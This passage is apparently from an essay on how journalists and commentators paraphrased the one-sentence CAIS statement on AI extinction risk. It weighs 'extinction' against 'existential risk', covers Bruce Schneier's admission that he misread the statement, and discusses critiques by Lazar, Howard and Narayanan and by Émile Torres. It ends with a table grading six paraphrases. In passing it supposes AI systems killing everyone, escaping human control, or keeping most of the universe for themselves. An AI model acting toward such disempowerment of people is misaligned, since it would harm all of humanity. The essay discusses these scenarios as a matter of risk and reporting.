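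Kestin and Soares compared their result with two earlier polls that used the same wording, which makes the comparison possible even though the three groups were very different. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. But in their summary, Kestin and Soares wrote that people want attention for AI "alongside other existential risks". Like Sunak, they applied "existential" to pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

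An online database entry dated 30 May 2025 is titled *CAIS Statement on AI Existential Risk*, a title the Center never gave the statement. The entry quotes the sentence exactly and carries a tick and the word "Verified". A reader who copied both the quotation and the heading would get the title wrong.

### September 2026

Journalists faced the same choice in September 2026, over a blunter text. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) put "Kill Us All" in its headline and "the existential threat posed by AI" directly underneath. The second phrase is a fair enough paraphrase of Coxon if "existential" is read in its everyday sense.

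The Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, lost more of Coxon's meaning than Zeteo did. Huamani paraphrased Coxon as saying that some people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, but that phrase also covers dangers far short of extinction, such as a bad flu season. She also added "some", where Coxon had written "the people building AI". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) began with researchers who calculate "the risk of human extinction", then gave odds of 10%, 20% and higher for "AI catastrophe", as if the two were the same event.

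Sometimes "extinction" was too strong a word. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported for Semafor that leading figures had backed Coxon, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. But Semafor's summary of Christiano's remark described a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. "Existential", in the technical sense, would have fit his remark better.

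Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied more cautiously that he did not know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", but that he saw a number of ways AI could go poorly for humanity. Zeteo included Wolfe among its nine experts warning that AI could kill us all very soon.

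## When the change of word misreports the signatories

The complaint against "existential risk" is an argument in three steps:

1. The signatories endorsed a single sentence, which is about extinction.
2. Existential risk covers more than extinction.
3. So a writer who reports that they warned of "existential risk" credits them with a view they did not sign.

The argument works against some paraphrases and fails against others, including the most common one.

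### Testing the three steps

The signatories fairly clearly endorsed the sentence itself. On the Center for AI Safety page it has its own heading, "The Statement", and a form further down invites people to "sign the statement". The organisers wanted to get x-risk talked about, and everyone who signed helped them do it, but signatories didn't necessarily share all the organisers' aims. The Center had kept the text to one sentence so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. Plenty of signatories do worry about existential risk in the wide sense, including Kasirzadeh, who has written about it. A reporter who wants to say that a signatory has this worry should cite that person's writing, because the signature alone doesn't show it.

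Whether existential risk covers more than extinction depends on who is using the term. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who signed the statement, says in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the terminology is not uniform and that it is not completely clear which events count. Guthmann (2022), in *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym*, suspected that people sometimes write "x-risk" when they mean extinction risk simply because they want an abbreviation.

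Readers had the same argument on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for years, under a post called *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom*. One wrote, "to me, it's only an x-risk if, you know, you die!" Another pointed out that a war is "existential" for a country if it could destroy the country, and that nobody would use the word for a war that only slowed its growth. Others defended Bostrom's wider sense, one of them because it reminds people that humanity's far future is also at stake.

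The second step therefore holds for the technical term but not for the way many people talk. A writer who uses "existential risk" to mean extinction, and whose readers understand it that way, has not misreported anyone. But a newspaper or a widely read blog also has readers who take the term in its technical sense.

An exchange on LessWrong contains an argument for the substitution even when "existential risk" is used in its technical sense. Under the Center's launch-day announcement, a commenter asked which aspect of AI risk the signatories considered "existential", and doubted that they all agreed. Somebody objected that the statement "does not mention existential risk", only extinction, and received the reply, "Which makes it an existential risk."

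The objection is correct that the statement says "risk of extinction" and not "existential risk", but the second still follows from the first. If extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, which assumes that no worthy successors would carry on after us, then a risk of extinction is an existential risk. The statement also implies that the risk is real, so "AI poses an existential risk" follows from what the signatories signed.

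The answer's writer thought the word's meaning was obvious, but used a definition that differs from both Bostrom's and the everyday sense as applied to humanity. That definition, which the writer credited to the Future of Life Institute, said that an existential risk could "eliminate all of humanity or, at the very least, kill large swaths" of the world's population. By that standard, a war that killed a billion people would be existential even if the world recovered within a century. The other two senses exclude such a war.

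### Where the reply fails

A writer misreports the signatories by putting the wider term into their demand. The statement does not imply that "existential risk from AI should be a global priority." Suppose a group of doctors signs a letter saying that screening for bowel cancer should be a national priority. A newspaper could fairly report that they regard a form of cancer as a serious danger, but not that they want screening for cancer to be a national priority, because that would include cancers for which they might think screening does more harm than good.

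Replacing "risk of extinction" with "existential risk", in the technical sense, adds permanent tyranny, unrecoverable collapse and disempowerment to the things that governments ought to prevent. The abstract of the Harvard survey made this change.

Most of the signatories probably want to prevent those outcomes as well as extinction, but a person can consistently want to prevent only extinction. In the LessWrong discussion of doom and x-risk, one participant wrote that AI systems would probably be "better stewards of the cosmic endowment than people" (the endowment being the resources of the reachable universe), and that he or she was to a first approximation "just concerned with doom and not xrisk". Someone with that view could sign a sentence about extinction and refuse one about existential risk. So could someone who thinks that tyranny matters enormously but is a job for ordinary politics,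 or who finds talk of "permanent" outcomes too speculative to act on.

The wide sense can also cover outcomes in which humanity survives. The post on doom and x-risk describes AIs that leave humanity the solar system and keep the rest of the reachable universe, some four billion galaxies, for themselves. Its author counted this as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, though many people would not call it doom, and argued that a person could consistently put doom at 20% and x-risk at 90% or more. A commenter disagreed that the example qualified, because Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might include AIs that people built. Whoever is right, it would be strange to report that several hundred people had asked the world's governments to prioritize preventing this outcome alongside pandemics.

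"Existential" also hides the fact that everyone would die. People apply the word to companies, states and the climate, so a reader can pass over it without picturing anything in particular. "Extinction" is harder to pass over. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, of those who did not, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, although some of these allowed that it might pose other risks. They had taken the word literally. If the statement had said "existential risk", it would be much less clear what they were rejecting.

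Reporting a warning of mass death as one of extinction can also mislead. Paul Christiano's warning in September 2026 included the words "Most people could die", and Chivers reported it under a headline about human extinction. If a tenth of humanity survived, some 800 million people would remain, and they might rebuild.

### A signatory who did not mean it

The argument so far has assumed that the signatories believed the sentence they signed, but at least one did not. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security who lectures at Harvard, had signed the statement that week when he wrote in a blog post of 1 June 2023, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He was surprised by the headlines and quoted those from the *New York Times* and the BBC, which both included "extinction". He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and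 nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had believed that the statement said this.

His account of the mistake is believable because it fits what he had already been saying. In a talk at the RSA Conference, a security industry conference, he had argued that humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of government. Bad incentives and hacking, combined with new technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, could then have "catastrophic consequences for society". When he received the statement, he grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons and reasoned that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote, "and not the relative comparisons."

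He still thought people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots, because such systems act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. But he quoted his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he called the fear of AI more a mirror of our own society than a sign of the future, and he expected to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived. He ended by telling himself not to sign group statements.

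On launch day, an enthusiastic commenter on the Center's announcement wrote that none of the signatories could now claim never to have said that AI could cause extinction. The commenter later added that this might not hold. Schneier's post appeared two days after the statement.

An exact quotation shows what Schneier signed, but not that he believed what the words imply. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety list still included his name. A careful reporter can write that hundreds of people signed a warning about extinction, but "hundreds of experts believe AI could cause extinction" is a further claim, and it is wrong about Schneier. No one knows how many other signatories read the sentence as he did. One reader of the announcement suggested asking every signatory to rate the probability of each kind of AI risk, which would have been more informative than a list of names.

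Schneier's case does not justify changing the word, however. The newspapers that printed "extinction" reported the text correctly, and Schneier admitted that he had misread it. "Existential threat" would not have described his opinion any better.

### Critics of the word "extinction"

Schneier's mistake was easier to make because the statement puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most people who worry about those two expect them to kill a great many people, but not everyone. A commenter on the Center's announcement objected that nuclear war cannot cause extinction and so does not belong beside AI. If the comparison is about severity, a reader might reasonably conclude that the AI risk is also survivable, and "catastrophic" would then be the best summary.

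The grammar counts against that conclusion. The statement applies "extinction" only to AI, and it groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war under the looser term "societal-scale risks". A city council could make fire safety a priority alongside flooding without implying that fires and floods do the same kind of damage. Still, the objection is partly fair as a criticism of the drafting, because the comparison encourages readers to think of a milder danger than the one named.

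Other critics understood the word and disliked it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked, "And why focus on extinction in particular?" They argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that in mid-2023 the world faced a continuing pandemic and a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity, they argued, they should call for those systems to be eliminated, and the company heads among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Signatories who thought such systems were still some way off should instead give more weight to harms already under way, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine freedom.

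They guessed that most signatories were in the second group. Schneier agreed, but it was still a guess, and it was about opinion in 2023, well before warnings like Hubinger's that extinction could come within a decade. The dilemma also leaves out the view, which many people hold about other dangers, that a distant threat can need early work because the work takes a long time.

How far this criticism succeeds depends on which word one thinks the signatories used. Lazar and colleagues named governments that use AI to destroy freedom as a danger the statement neglects. If the statement had referred to existential risk in the wide sense, it would have covered a permanent tyranny of that kind, and there would have been no reason to ask "why extinction in particular?" Readers who know the statement only through the paraphrase may therefore find the criticism unfair, but the question was a fair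 one about the actual wording, "risk of extinction." The complaint about urgency applies to either wording.

Their reading of "from AI" is less well supported, because the phrase covers both an autonomous rogue system and a person using AI to do harm. They took it to imply the first, and replied that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much earlier.

Émile Torres, the philosopher who has criticised attempts to define existential risk, went further and questioned what "extinction" meant to some of the people who signed. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an essay for Salon, separated three meanings:

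- Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever.
- Final extinction happens when the species dies out and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Most people mean the terminal kind of extinction. Torres argued that an influential group in the technology world cares only about the other two. The group's members, whom Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call "TESCREALists", share some of seven overlapping outlooks. These include transhumanism, which favours using technology to move beyond human biology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. People who think this way might welcome the disappearance of our species if conscious digital minds replaced it. They dread an AI that kills everyone and then fills the universe with something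 worthless, as in the well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns all matter into paperclips.

Torres said only that "many notable signatories" think like this and that at least 90% of the Center's funding came from the same community. The essay's best example is Sam Altman, who signed the statement and who put his name down in 2018 to have his brain preserved so that it might one day be digitised. But wanting to live on in a computer is very different from accepting everyone else's death. Several of the most startling quotations come from people Torres does not identify as signatories, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who cheerfully expected the human race to be in its last century.

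The signatories are also too varied for the statement to depend on a private meaning of "extinction". They do include Ray Kurzweil, a famous advocate of merging people with machines. But in 2024 the Center for AI Safety page also listed Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US nuclear regulator, and Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford. Angela Kane, who once ran disarmament at the United Nations, had signed, as had the environmental writer Bill McKibben, a former prime minister of Nepal and an Apollo astronaut. People of such different backgrounds were publicly agreeing to the word's ordinary meaning. Schneier's case shows that a few may have missed even that, but he overlooked the word rather than giving it a private meaning.

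In practice, the two meanings usually apply to the same events. If a badly designed AI killed everyone next year, that would be terminal extinction for McKibben and normative extinction for a transhumanist, and both could sign a sentence asking governments to prevent it. They would disagree about a future in which people gradually gave way to admirable machines, but the 22-word statement does not address that case.

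Torres wrote that final and normative extinction are the only kinds of extinction this group would count as an "existential catastrophe". If that is right, "existential risk" describes what these signatories fear more accurately than the statement they signed does. It would still be the wrong description of what Kane or Luby agreed to.

### Six paraphrases judged

The table applies the technical sense of "existential" where the word appears, and judges each paraphrase as if it stood alone.

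| Paraphrase | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Exact, but shortened | Only the comparison with other risks is missing. |
| Experts warned that AI could cause human extinction | Faithful | "Could" fits a risk whose size the signatories left open. |
| Industry leaders warned that AI might one day pose an existential threat to humanity | Fair but vague | It follows from the statement, but readers can't tell that everyone would die. |
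| Experts warned of catastrophic risk from AI | Too weak | Many catastrophes leave survivors who recover. |
| Experts say reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority | Too broad | It adds tyranny, collapse and disempowerment to the demand. |
| Experts say AI will cause extinction | False | It turns a risk into a prediction. |

Context can change some of these verdicts. The paraphrase about an "existential threat" is close to the opening of the *New York Times* report, but Roose removed the vagueness by printing the full sentence directly beneath it. The paraphrase about making existential risk a global priority would be faithful in a publication that had told its readers it uses "existential risk" to mean extinction. "Catastrophic risk" is too weak for the statement, but it is the right term for what Schneier himself believes, and he used it in the title of his post.
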